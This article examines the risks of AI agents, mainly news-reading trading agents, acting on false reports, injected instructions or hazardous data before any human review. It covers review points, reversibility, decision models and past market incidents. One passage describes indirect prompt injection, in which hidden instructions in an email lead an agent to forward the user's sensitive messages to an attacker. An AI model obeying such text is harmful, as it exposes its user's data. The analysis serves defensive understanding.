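# Risks of AI agents acting on information before any human has reviewed it

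## What it means to act on information before anyone has reviewed it

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as placing orders, sending messages or running code. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes assistants that run code, agents that browse the open web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's environment. Much of the information these systems act on comes from news feeds, emails, web pages and software releases written by people their owners have never met, and they often act on it before anyone on the owner's side has checked it.

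Here, review means a check by a person who has the time, information and authority to stop the action. Someone who watches trades scroll past has no time to stop them. Someone who clicks "approve" on a one-line summary has too little information, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that such confirmation steps may create only the illusion of oversight.

Much of the early evidence and the simplest example come from financial markets, where trading programs were reading news and acting on it years before language models could use tools.

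### From headline to order

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built an agent that trades shares for its owner, using 130 lines of code around a single call to a small language model. Some US brokers now let customers connect agents to real accounts. Such an agent might receive a headline saying that police have arrested the chief executive of a listed company.

The agent's software first ingests the headline. It collects the text from a newswire or a social network and sets it beside the day's other news and a snapshot of the market, meaning recent prices and trading volume. The language model then interprets the text (an arrest is bad news for the company) and decides what to do about it. Last, the software acts by sending an order to a broker. Wang and Saxena write the whole process as one function:

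$$\pi(m_d, x_d) = (\alpha_d, q_d, tp_d, sl_d)$$

The inputs on day $d$ are the market snapshot $m_d$ and the text $x_d$. The output is an action $\alpha_d$ (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares $q_d$, a price $tp_d$ at which to take a profit, and a price $sl_d$ at which to sell automatically to limit a loss.

That function has no term for whether $x_d$ is true. The agent's policy is to treat news as evidence and act on it, so an agent that sells because of a report of an invented arrest has followed its rules exactly. The agent also interprets the news and decides what to do in the same model call, so a person cannot intervene between the two steps. The steps are the same outside finance. A coding agent ingests a notice of a new software release, interprets it as something its project needs, decides to install it, and runs the installer.

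In financial markets, an order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity of a security, at the best price on offer or within a stated limit. Liquidity is the ability to trade without moving the price much. *Liquidity or Marketability*, an official US guide for investors, says that holders of an illiquid stock may take a bigger loss if they must sell in a hurry. Much of a stock's liquidity comes from market makers, which *Market Maker*, a page from the US securities regulator (the SEC), defines as firms that stand ready to buy and sell the stock continuously at a publicly quoted price. They must honour that price only for a modest number of shares, so several of them may fill a large order at different prices.

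Whoever reads a piece of news first can profit by trading against quotes posted before it came out. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) explain in *First to “Read” the News* that slower traders may therefore hold back after a release, which reduces liquidity just as orders arrive.

ESMA's *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2022), a ruling from the EU's markets regulator, quotes the EU's legal definition of algorithmic trading. A computer algorithm must set the terms of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, "with limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes software that only picks which exchange should receive an order. It depends on what the program decides, whatever technology it uses, so an agent that chooses to sell in response to a headline fits the wording.

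A trading halt is a pause in trading, which an exchange may order or a sharp price move may trigger automatically. According to the US guide *Trading Halts and Delays*, the most common regulatory halt comes when a company has news pending. Markets already use this halt to give people time to assess the news before trading on it.

### Where a person can step in

A human can review before the agent reads the content, before it acts, or after it has acted but while someone can still undo the effect.

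Before the agent ingests anything, a person decides what may reach it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who route outside tools through directories of vetted ones, and suggests limiting an email agent to messages from trusted senders. This adds no delay when news breaks. But people cannot vet every item, so they vet sources instead, and a trusted source can become unreliable without warning. In 2013, for example, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House.

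A person can review an agent's action before or after it happens. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the first "pre-facto validation", in which the agent proposes an action and a person approves it, and the second "post-facto validation", in which the agent acts and a person judges the result. They argue that the later check is often much easier, because seeing what a block of code did is usually simpler than reading it and predicting what it will do. But the later check is only worth having if the person can reverse what the agent did. Where an action can't be undone, *GoEX* falls back on "damage confinement", such as letting an agent read email but not send it.

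*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A completed share trade meets only the first condition. Reversing it takes a willing counterparty, and other market participants have already seen the price. The trader can only compensate for it by making an opposite trade at the current price. If an order is still waiting for a match, its owner can cancel it.

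Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers read-only calls, and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in the class for effects that nobody can undo. These ratings are drafts. One of the two reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI assistance, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft. Of the 73 that differed, 67 were higher and six were lower, so the draft seems more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

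### Injected instructions, false reports and hazardous data

An injected instruction is text in a page, message or file that an agent treats as an order even though its user did not give it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the system does not clearly separate instructions it should trust from outside data it should only read. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent responds by collecting sensitive messages from the inbox and forwarding them to the attacker.

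A false report is a claim about the world that is fabricated, mistaken or out of date but reads like genuine news. It contains no order, and Wang and Saxena distinguish it from an injected instruction by what the attacker corrupts, which is the agent's evidence rather than its orders. A filter can search a news article for commands, which don't belong there, but no filter that sees only the words can tell an invented arrest from a real one reported in the same style. Telling them apart requires provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who issued the content and when, or a comparison with something outside the text.

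Hazardous data is content that does harm when it is run, loaded or relied on, such as a malicious software package or a faulty update. The harm can be unintentional, since a faulty update can come from an honest supplier and have correct provenance.

One item can belong to two of these kinds at once. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool may both run malicious code and return text containing injected instructions.

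### An old story with a new date

The definitions are harder to apply to a case from September 2008, which Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed minute by minute in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* had correctly reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. Almost six years later, on a Sunday, the article appeared in the list of most-viewed business stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*. On Monday morning an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies, and at about 10:53 sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for professional investors. The parent company's share price, which had been $11.85, began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00. The Nasdaq exchange halted trading in the stock at about 11:07.

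Accounts differ on whether the page carried a wrong date or merely lacked the right one. Benton's *Internet-fueled Panic Rocks United Stock*, a digest of press coverage, reports that, according to Google, its crawler found the story with the weekend's date on it. Schaper reported for the US broadcaster NPR that the research firm insisted the date was 8 September 2008, and that the publisher replied that the content clearly concerned 2002. The text contained at least one clue to the story's age, a share price of 97 cents for a stock then trading near $12.

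The story was a false report, not an injected instruction, since it contained no commands. Its account of 2002 was accurate, but a news item implies that its events are recent, and people traded on that false implication. Age alone would not have made the story false. Carvalho and colleagues contrast it, as a story with no bearing on United's prospects, with a front-page article about a drug company's scientific discovery. That article moved the drug company's share price months after the findings had appeared, but the findings still had some bearing on the company's prospects.

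The case also shows why "relied on" needs a careful reading in the definition of hazardous data. Investors relied on the article and lost money, so under a loose reading every false report would qualify. A workable distinction is whether the harm depends on someone believing the data. A false report does harm by misleading its reader, whereas a malicious package damages the machine that runs it whatever anyone believes.

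The *Tribune* really had written the article, so a check on the publisher would have passed it, and only a check on the date would have caught the problem. A person had read the story and passed it on, but that person was looking for news to forward and had no power over the trades that followed. An agent that sold 100 shares at the low and bought them back near $11.25 to reverse the sale when trading resumed at 12:30 would have lost $825.

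A report can also be false when people act on it, even if later events resemble what it described. On 7 April 2025, accounts on the social network X claimed that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China, and traders bought on the claim. *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025), a PolitiFact fact-check, rated the claim false because Hassett had given only a noncommittal answer in an interview. On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day delay for some tariffs on all countries except China.

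### Errors that need no bad content

Agents also make mistakes when the information they act on is good. In Patil and colleagues' running example, a user asks an assistant to send an important email to their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive one to the wrong person. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested ways for agents to specify edits to computer code and found that edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of files when the lines had shifted by one. Many such errors produce no error message. A trading program makes a similar mistake if it reads an accurate article about a merger and trades the shares of the bank that advised on it.

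These failures call for different remedies. Althoubi's automatic check caught 95.8% of invalid commands before they ran, with a false-positive rate (the share of genuine items that a safeguard wrongly blocks) of 10.0%. Such a check would not catch the order to sell prompted by the invented arrest, because the order itself is well formed. Checking where information came from does not help when an agent misreads a genuine article. The 97-cent share price falls between these two kinds of failure, because the content was bad but a careful reader could have noticed.

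### A third of a second against twenty minutes

RavenPack, whose software scores news for traders, delivered its scores about 300 milliseconds after Dow Jones released a story, according to von Beschwitz and colleagues. Trading programs use the scores to determine which companies a story concerns and whether it is good or bad for them.

Correcting a report takes much longer than processing it automatically. In Czopek's timeline of the tariff rumour, the market began to climb at 10:09 and the first post on X appeared at 10:11. At 10:33, a CNBC correspondent relayed the White House press secretary's denial on air. That was 22 minutes after the first post, or 4,400 times as long as RavenPack needed to score a story. In the United case, 23 minutes passed between the summary sent to Bloomberg and the first headline carrying the airline's denial.

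The comparison is rough because RavenPack scored a professional newswire rather than posts on X, a score still has to be turned into an order, and agents built on language models may well be slower. Even so, an agent that took 30 seconds would have acted more than 20 minutes before the denial.

The exposure window is the time from when bad content arrives until it is recognised and withdrawn. It often has no clear end, because the content can keep spreading after the first warning. The market news site ForexLive warned at 10:14 that the source of the tariff headline was unclear, but Reuters then published a story based on CNBC's coverage and had to withdraw it. People can also mistake early trades for confirmation. The people behind one X account with 850,000 followers told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had judged the headline credible partly because the market was moving. The Frontier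 Model Forum also raises the danger that an agent that keeps a memory between tasks may go on using a false premise long after the source is gone.

People accept all this partly because new information loses its value quickly. Once others have traded on a piece of news, the price reflects it and the advantage is gone. Wang and Saxena limited their agent to a single model call because more elaborate designs take minutes to make each decision, and by then the advantage has faded. Waiting a few minutes for human review would have the same effect.

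Most tasks are less urgent. An agent that sorts invoices or answers routine email could usually wait an hour for someone to review what it reads. People skip that review because agents take in far more sources than any team of people could, and an owner who had to read everything first would have little use for the agent.

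## The theory of acting at once or checking first

Traders had to choose between speed and checking long before language models could place orders. In *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals*, Dugast and Foucault (2014) model speculators who receive a signal that may be true or false. A speculator can trade immediately and risk acting on false news, or first check whether the signal is true and risk the price moving in the meantime. More speculators trade immediately when news is more reliable and when the technology for fast trading is cheaper. Dugast and Foucault predict that cheaper technology makes prices more informative and "mini-flash crashes" (large price moves that quickly reverse) more frequent.

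### How a false signal moves a price, and who moves it back

The mechanics are easiest to follow in a revised version of the paper, Dugast and Foucault (2017), in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness*. An asset will eventually pay either 0 or 1, with equal probability, so its price starts at 1/2. At date 1 some speculators receive a raw signal $s$:

$$s = uV + (1-u)\varepsilon$$

With probability $\theta$, $u$ equals 1 and the signal $s$ is the true payoff $V$. Otherwise $u$ equals 0 and $s$ is a coin toss $\varepsilon$. Speculators who trade at date 1 can't see $u$. Other speculators receive the processed signal at date 2. It contains both $s$ and $u$, so they know whether the first group traded on information or on noise.

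All of them trade with a market maker who sees only the total of the orders. Some of those orders come from people who trade for unrelated reasons, so the market maker can't always work out what the speculators know. Let $\alpha_1$ be the number of speculators with the raw signal and $\alpha_2$ the number with the processed signal, both relative to the number of unrelated traders. As long as neither exceeds 1, the market maker works out the raw signal with probability $\alpha_1$. If it is good news, the price rises from 1/2 to $(1+\theta)/2$. If it was actually noise, the speculators who checked it sell, and with probability $\alpha_2$ their orders push the price back to 1/2. The probability of a rise that then reverses is therefore

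$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,\alpha_1\alpha_2}{2}$$

and a fall followed by a recovery is equally likely. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.75 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.5. If cheaper technology raises $\alpha_1$ from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of a reversed jump in either direction rises from 7.5% to 10%. Genuine signals also reach the price at date 1 more often, so both of the 2014 predictions follow from the same increase in fast trading.

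That calculation holds the number of checkers fixed. In the revision's main result, the number can change, because speculators buy the processed signal only if they expect to profit from it. Cheap raw signals raise that profit when the raw signal is noise, because early traders leave checkers a wrong price to correct, and lower it when the raw signal is right, because the price already contains much of what checkers know. If $\theta$ is above about 0.29, the second effect always outweighs the first, and cheap raw signals drive out checking.

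So the revision predicts more informative prices only in the short run. In one example, $\theta$ is 0.75 and the processed signal costs 0.06 to produce. As the cost of the raw signal falls to about 0.06, demand for the processed signal drops from about 0.6 to zero. On a scale where a fully informative price scores 0.25, the later price scores 0.17 when raw signals are too expensive for anyone to buy and 0.14 when they are free. The journal version, *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018), also leads with this loss of information, and its abstract no longer mentions mini-flash crashes. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) derives a related effect for quantitative fund managers, who may search less hard for precise signals when data become abundant.

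The formula for reversals gives a zero chance of a reversal when nobody checks ($\alpha_2 = 0$), because a false price then stays in place until the asset pays out. A market with few sudden reversals may therefore have accurate early signals, or it may have nobody checking them.

The evidence for crowding out is suggestive. Dugast and Foucault cite two studies. Weller found that prices contained less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders were more active. Bai, Philippon and Savov found that prices had become less informative across all US stocks but more informative for the large companies in the S&P 500. They attributed the overall decline to changes in the kinds of companies that list their shares, which would explain it without any crowding out.

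### A rule for one agent

Each speculator in the model trades a single share, so a mistake loses about as much as a success earns. But an AI agent that sends money or installs software can cause a loss far larger than the possible gain.

Suppose a report is true with probability $p$. An agent that acts at once gains $G$ if the report is true and loses $L$ if it is false, so on average it earns $pG-(1-p)L$. An agent that checks first avoids the loss, but by the time it acts only a share $d$ of the gain is left, so on average it earns $pdG$. Acting at once is better when

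$$p(1-d)G > (1-p)L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{L}{L+(1-d)G}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the value lost by delaying action on true reports, and the right side is the loss prevented by checking false ones. With $G=100$, $L=1{,}000$ and $d=0.5$, the threshold is 1,000/1,050, or about 0.952. The agent should act at once only if more than 20 of every 21 such reports are true.

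An owner who asks only whether acting at once makes money will set the threshold for $p$ too low. Acting at once breaks even at $p = 1{,}000/1{,}100$, or about 0.909. At $p=0.93$ it earns an average of 23 per report, but checking first would earn 46.5.

The rule assumes that the check makes no errors and that its only downside is delay. If the check wrongly rejects a share $f$ of true reports, $d$ becomes $d(1-f)$, so these rejections count in the same way as delay. If it catches only a share $c$ of false reports, the right side becomes $c(1-p)L$, so a weak check justifies less delay than a strong one.

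$G$ and $d$ can partly be measured. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed US markets to trading agents and showed them each headline only after its publication time. In the 2026 price data, the part of a headline's price move that remained an hour after publication was not measurably above zero. An hour-long check would therefore leave $d$ close to zero for a trader who could have acted within seconds. But Wang's agents made decisions only once every five trading days, and in tests with two models they earned as much without headlines as with them. For agents that slow, $G$ is also close to zero, so the threshold is close to certainty and almost nothing is lost by checking.

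Badly designed tests can overstate $G$. Wang tried a rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and bet against them after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, because it could trade at a closing price set before some headlines appeared. When it had to wait for the next market opening after publication, it lost 0.067% per trade.

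$L$ can also be smaller than it looks, or even negative, for the fastest traders. *News Trading and Speed* (Foucault, Hombert and Roşu, 2016) models a speculator who can trade just ahead of incoming news. He sometimes buys an asset he considers overpriced, because he expects the news to push its price up briefly, and sells it later. A trader who is early enough could profit from a false report in the same way, at the expense of those who buy after him. An agent that reads public headlines is more likely to be one of the later buyers.

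### Attackers, permanent actions and crowds

The rule treats $p$ as a fixed property of the news, but an attacker can change it. With the numbers above, checking first becomes the better choice when there is more than one false report for every 20 true ones. In a feed with 1,000 true reports and 10 false ones, $p$ is 0.99 and acting at once is clearly right. An attacker can bring $p$ below the threshold by adding 41 false reports. Wang and Saxena put the cost of generating a fake post with a language model at under one cent, so the text for all 41 would cost less than 41 cents.

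An average over the whole feed also understates the danger, because the attacker chooses the company, writes the kind of report that makes agents act, and releases it when their losses would be largest. The relevant $p$ is the share of true reports among those that would trigger the action, which no one can estimate from past data if the attack is new. Dugast and Foucault find that reliable news attracts more fast traders, so a forgery would move the most money on the most trusted feed.

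$L$ depends on whether someone can undo the action. If reversing a mistaken action costs only 50, the threshold falls from 0.952 to 0.5, and acting first makes sense even when almost half the reports are false. If nobody can reverse it, $L$ is the full damage. A single large loss may also matter more than its effect on the average loss. At $p=0.96$, acting at once is still the better choice under the rule, but after 50 such reports there is an 87% chance that at least one was false. An owner can absorb that if each error is a bad trade, but perhaps not if one error publishes the customer database.

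Making each action smaller doesn't by itself change the threshold, since $G$ and $L$ shrink in proportion. Smaller actions help when losses grow faster than the size of the action, as they do with a large sell order in a thin market.

When many agents act together, each one's gain shrinks and its loss grows. In Dugast and Foucault's model, the expected profit from the raw signal is $\theta(1-\alpha_1)/2$, which falls to zero as the number of fast traders rises. If the report is false, the traders all have to reverse their trades at about the same time. Wang and Saxena expect this problem to be worse for AI agents than for people. Human traders interpret the same news differently, so some are willing to take the other side of a trade, whereas thousands of agents may read the same feeds through a few similar models. Their argument concerns a population of agents, but their backtest covered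 only one account.

Other people may bear part of the loss, such as investors whose automatic sell orders go through at the bottom of a false crash. If the agent's owner bears only a tenth of the 1,000 loss, the owner's threshold for acting at once falls to 100/150, or about 0.667. At $p=0.8$ the owner earns an average of 60 by acting at once and 40 by checking, so the owner gains 20 by not checking. But acting at once costs everyone else an average of 180, so the combined result is an average loss of 120.

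Even this may overstate the value of speed, because in trading much of $G$ is someone else's loss. Dugast and Foucault note that trading in their model is a zero-sum game. They add that informative prices can benefit society by helping companies decide what to invest in. It is hard to see, though, how getting a price right a few seconds earlier would improve those decisions.

### What a wait buys

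The simplest check is to wait and see whether someone exposes the report as false. Suppose the time until exposure follows an exponential distribution, which means that a false report is equally likely to come to light in any given minute, however long it has already survived. If the median is $m$ minutes, the share exposed within $t$ minutes is

$$1-2^{-t/m}$$

With a median of ten minutes, a five-minute wait catches about 29% of false reports. Each further ten minutes catches half of those that remain, so catching 95% takes about 43 minutes. A report that hasn't been found false by the end of the wait is also more likely to be true. The last column of the table shows this for a feed in which 90% of reports are true before the wait.

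| Wait | Share of false reports exposed | Chance that a surviving report is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 29.3% | 92.7% |
| 10 minutes | 50.0% | 94.7% |
| 20 minutes | 75.0% | 97.3% |
| 30 minutes | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| 60 minutes | 98.4% | 99.8% |

A short wait can be worse than no wait. With $p=0.9$ and the same gains and losses as before, acting at once loses an average of 10 per report. A five-minute wait that uses up half the gain loses about 26, because the agent gives up 45 in expected gains to avoid only about 29 in expected losses. Ignoring the report would lose nothing. But if the task is not urgent and 99% of the gain survives the wait, the same five minutes produces an average gain of about 18. Short waits are therefore much better suited to an agent that pays invoices than to one that trades on headlines.

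The time it takes to expose a false report may not follow an exponential distribution. In both the 2025 tariff rumour and the 2008 United Airlines case, more than 20 minutes passed before a denial reached the news. If every false report took that long, a five-minute wait would catch none of them, while a 25-minute wait might catch nearly all.

Waiting also helps only if someone else investigates in the meantime. If cheap fast trading drives out the people who check, as it can in Dugast and Foucault's revised model, the median exposure time should rise. If the median were 20 minutes, a five-minute wait would catch only 16% of problems. If every agent waits for the others to find the problem, no one may be investigating it.

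### What a filter can learn from the text alone

Filtering reports by their wording could avoid the wait, but Wang and Saxena argue that no such filter can reliably tell a well-made false report from a true one. Their argument assumes that the filter marks each item as safe or suspect using only its text, with no second source or market data. A fabricated report of a chief executive's arrest can have the same structure, vocabulary and kind of detail as a genuine one. The two differ in whether the arrest happened, which is not a property of the text. So to the extent that they look alike to the filter, it can't block more false reports without blocking a comparable number of genuine ones.

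A standard result in statistics makes "to the extent" precise. For any filter $D$ that sees only the text,

$$\Pr(D=\text{block}\mid\text{false})-\Pr(D=\text{block}\mid\text{true}) \le \mathrm{TV}(F,T)$$

Here $F$ and $T$ are the distributions of false and true texts, and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 if $F$ and $T$ are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If they are identical, a filter that blocks 90% of false texts also blocks 90% of true ones.

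The argument depends on how closely false reports resemble true ones. If a report gives two different dates for the same arrest, a filter can catch the contradiction without consulting anything else, but a careful forger can correct the dates, or copy an old genuine report and change the name. Wang and Saxena's experiments also suggest that real breaking news shares the features that make a fake persuasive, such as a named source and an urgent tone.

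Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, tested whether language models can detect false financial news from the text alone. They took 1,826 paragraphs of real news and had a language model make a small change to each by reversing a direction, altering a number, exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. Fourteen language models then judged single paragraphs without the original. The best was right 53.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and the best result with worked examples was 56.7%. When the models were given the original beside the altered version, they identified the type of change 85% to 97% of the time. This was a different task, since it had already established that one paragraph was false, but it shows that the models could detect the changes when they had the original for comparison.

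Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, seem to contradict this. They trained models on labelled examples from the same benchmark and reached 95.4% and 96.3% accuracy on two test sets, still using only the text. But the fakes their system missed were concentrated in stories for which neither the true nor the altered version had appeared in training. In one example, the two versions differ only in whether Hilton's shares had risen 11.2% or 0.6% since the last earnings report, and nothing in the wording shows which is right. Hoang and Nguyen don't interpret their result as memorisation, but their smallest model scored 96% after training while their largest scored about 50% without it. The models therefore probably learned either facts about particular stories or patterns in how the program wrote the fakes, and neither would help much against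 a new story from a forger with a different style.

Even 96% accuracy would be less useful in a real feed, because half the items in this test were false. If a feed contains 10,000 items, of which 100 are false, a filter that is right 96% of the time on both kinds catches 96 false items and blocks 396 genuine ones. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the blocked items, but an agent that ignored them would miss a lot of real news.

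Old news may be easier to recognise than fabricated news. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to pick out news that was both new and important. They wrongly picked old filings and company reports in about 0.6% of decisions, and live articles that were repetitive or unimportant in about 20.9%. The test did not measure whether agents could tell true news from false. And in the United case, the old share price in the story looked wrong only to readers who knew the current one.

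Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their argument does not cover evidence from outside the text. One of the larger models they tested rejected planted market data that contradicted its own data, but usually still acted on an invented arrest, which its data could not contradict. Checking the arrest requires another source, and the value of the check depends on whether that source is independent. Suppose a report has a 90% chance of being true, and a second outlet confirms 80% of true reports but only 5% of false ones. Its confirmation raises the chance to 99.3%. If the second outlet just copies the first, it confirms true and false reports equally often, so the chance stays at 90%.

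A digital signature from the company concerned would also help, but Wang and Saxena point out that it proves who made a claim, not that the claim is true. Early rumours lack such a signature even when they are true, so an agent that required one would have to wait for the official announcement.

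## Markets that traded on false news

Several false reports have reached markets through genuine channels, including a news agency's Twitter account and a newswire's feed. Records of these incidents show how far prices moved, how long a correction took and, in some cases, who passed the error on. It is much harder to tell how much of the trading was automatic, and the best evidence comes from a statistical study of software that reads news for traders.

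### United Airlines, September 2008

A person forwarded the old bankruptcy story to professional investors, and the timing suggests that people also began the selling. The steep fall started about four minutes after the summary went to Bloomberg's service, a slow reaction for a program that reads news. A headline citing the article appeared on Bloomberg News terminals about three minutes after the share price reached its low, too late to have caused the crash, so the summary, or word of it, probably did.

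At $3.00, the share had lost 76% of the previous day's closing price of $12.30. It then climbed to about $8 before Nasdaq halted trading, so buyers had reversed more than half of the fall before Bloomberg carried the airline's denial at 11:16. Some of them may have noticed that the story was old, and others may simply have thought the price too low. Bloomberg posted its own correction at 11:29, explaining that the story dated from December 2002. When trading resumed an hour later, anyone could have known the news was false, yet the share still closed at $10.92, down 11.2% on the day.

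*Washington Post* reporter Frank Ahrens told PBS NewsHour that more than 15 million shares changed hands within minutes. According to a study by Lei and Li, cited by Carvalho and colleagues, traders used a type of order designed to take whatever liquidity was available during that morning's sharp moves. Trades became more frequent and spread across more exchanges, but individual trades did not get larger. Order-splitting software would produce that pattern, though it may only have been carrying out people's decisions.

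Investors also sold shares in American, Continental, Delta and US Airways, which the story was not about. These shares fell at the same time as United's, by between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points, and closed between 2.5% and 5.3% down. At the low, the five airlines together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value, of which United accounted for $1.2 billion.

In *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), Carvalho and colleagues estimated where United's share price would have been without the false story. Their model predicts the share's returns from those of the whole stock market, an airline index and crude oil. After three trading sessions the price was still below the model's plausible range, and it did not reach the predicted level until the seventh day. The estimate is uncertain, because the model explains only about 40% of the share's normal movements.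 The researchers could not explain why the price stayed low for days after a public correction. They tested whether poor liquidity, investors' aversion to uncertainty or that month's banking crisis could account for it, and found no support for any of them.

Bloomberg published its correction less than 40 minutes after the summary, but the effect on the price lasted about a week.

### The Associated Press tweet, April 2013

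At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 145 points. Losses reached $200 billion, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*. The market recovered within minutes.

Observers disagreed about who or what had started the selling. Scientific American, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, blamed programs that scan news feeds and had treated the tweet as real news. Two days after the hack, Fortune reported a different explanation from Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex. He found that high-frequency trading firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, and most that trade on news follow only specific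 events, such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader therefore thought people had made the first trades, and programs designed to follow the market joined in once prices began to fall.

Fifteen seconds is long enough for a person to read one sentence and sell, so his account is plausible. But the delay does not rule out news-reading programs, because someone could have built one to wait until several other accounts had repeated a claim. Trading firms had been able to feed tweets into their programs since 2009, using software from a company called Streambase. Timing alone cannot settle the dispute, and von Beschwitz and colleagues also left it open when they described the episode in 2015.

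Even in Hunsader's account, machines made the fall worse. He estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds, a faster drop than in the flash crash of 2010. A program that never reads news can still act on a false report by reacting to the trades of people who believed it.

It is also unclear who lost money. Prices returned to their earlier levels within a few minutes, so only those who traded in that time were affected. Hunsader thought mutual funds and other slow traders had lost small amounts to faster ones, losses he called "paper cuts".

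### Dow Jones's test headlines, October 2017

Between 9:34 and 9:36 am on 10 October 2017, Dow Jones's newswire ran false headlines about Google buying Apple for $9 billion. Dow Jones said in a statement, quoted in iMediaEthics' *Dow Jones posts fake news about Google buying Apple*, that it had accidentally published material from a technology test. Its chief executive ordered a review of the company's news and technology processes.

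Apple's and Google's share prices rose briefly after a false story that Google was buying Apple, according to TNW (2017), even though the story was absurd. The supposed price was about 1% of Apple's value, which was more than $800 billion. One headline reported that Google had said "Yay". According to the text, Steve Jobs had suggested the deal in his will. It also gave Larry Page a title at Google that he had not held since 2015.

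Apple's shares rose, but anyone who believed the reported terms should have sold them, because a sale of the whole company for $9 billion would have made them worth about a hundredth of their market price. If the headlines caused the rise, the buyers were probably reacting only to the news of a takeover, which usually raises the share price of the company being bought. A program that scores headlines could make that mistake, and so could a person in a hurry. The rise may also have been a coincidence, since prices often jump around in the first minutes of the trading day.

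A filter that knew Apple's approximate value could have blocked this story, though a forger would have chosen a more believable price.

### The tariff headline, April 2025

People spread the tariff rumour of 7 April 2025 at almost every step. It was apparently a distorted version of Kevin Hassett's answer to a question on Fox News at about 8:30 am. At 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, which had about 700 followers, posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Two minutes later the much larger Walter Bloomberg account, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim.

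The business channel CNBC then aired the claim. According to Jones (2025), in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause' triggered a wild stock*, the anchor Carl Quintanilla told viewers, "I think we can go with this headline". His colleague David Faber said they would try to find out where it came from, but the claim appeared in an on-screen banner moments later. CNBC corrected it on air about 20 minutes after first reporting it.

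The Dow had been down 1,700 points that morning. Jones reports that it recovered the loss and rose more than 800 points, then fell back to a loss of 629. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* puts the swing at $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, using Dow Jones Market Data.

CNBC's anchors used the headline to explain a sudden rally, and the people behind Walter Bloomberg then took that rally as confirmation of the headline. Both groups treated the headline and the rally as independent evidence, though the two may have had the same origin. An agent that uses price movements to confirm news could make the same mistake much faster.

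Accounts also differ on whether the posts on X started the rally. NPR reported that they appeared to have done so, but in Czopek's timeline the market was already climbing two minutes before the first post. The person behind Hammer Capital later said that unnamed trading desks had begun sending out the headline at 10:09. If that is true, professional traders saw the claim first and X only spread it. Prices may instead have begun to rise for an unrelated reason before the rumour pushed them further. Nobody has shown whether a person or a program placed the first orders.

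### The tanker post, March 2026

On 10 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a post on US Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account said that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil shipments. Oil traders had spent days preparing for a long closure of the strait, so the claim was very good news for supply. The White House confirmed that it was false, according to AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker* (2026).

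Fortune (2026) reported that the price of West Texas Intermediate, the US crude oil benchmark, fell by as much as 19%. An exchange-traded fund linked to oil futures lost $84 million in market value within ten minutes. The US energy secretary's post about the Navy escorting a tanker disappeared minutes after it went up, and oil then regained some of its losses, according to L'Orient Today's *US energy secretary's post saying US Navy escorted tanker* (2026).

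The post did not cause the whole fall. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reports that prices "extended declines" after it appeared, so they were already falling. Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) gives a price of about $81 a barrel at 1:40 pm, 14% below Monday's settlement price, but that drop includes all price movement since Monday. The 19% may also include earlier losses.

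Wright blamed a "miscommunication in our department" and promised to review its future posts personally, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026). His review would add a human check at the publisher, but neither traders nor the owners of agents can make sure it happens.

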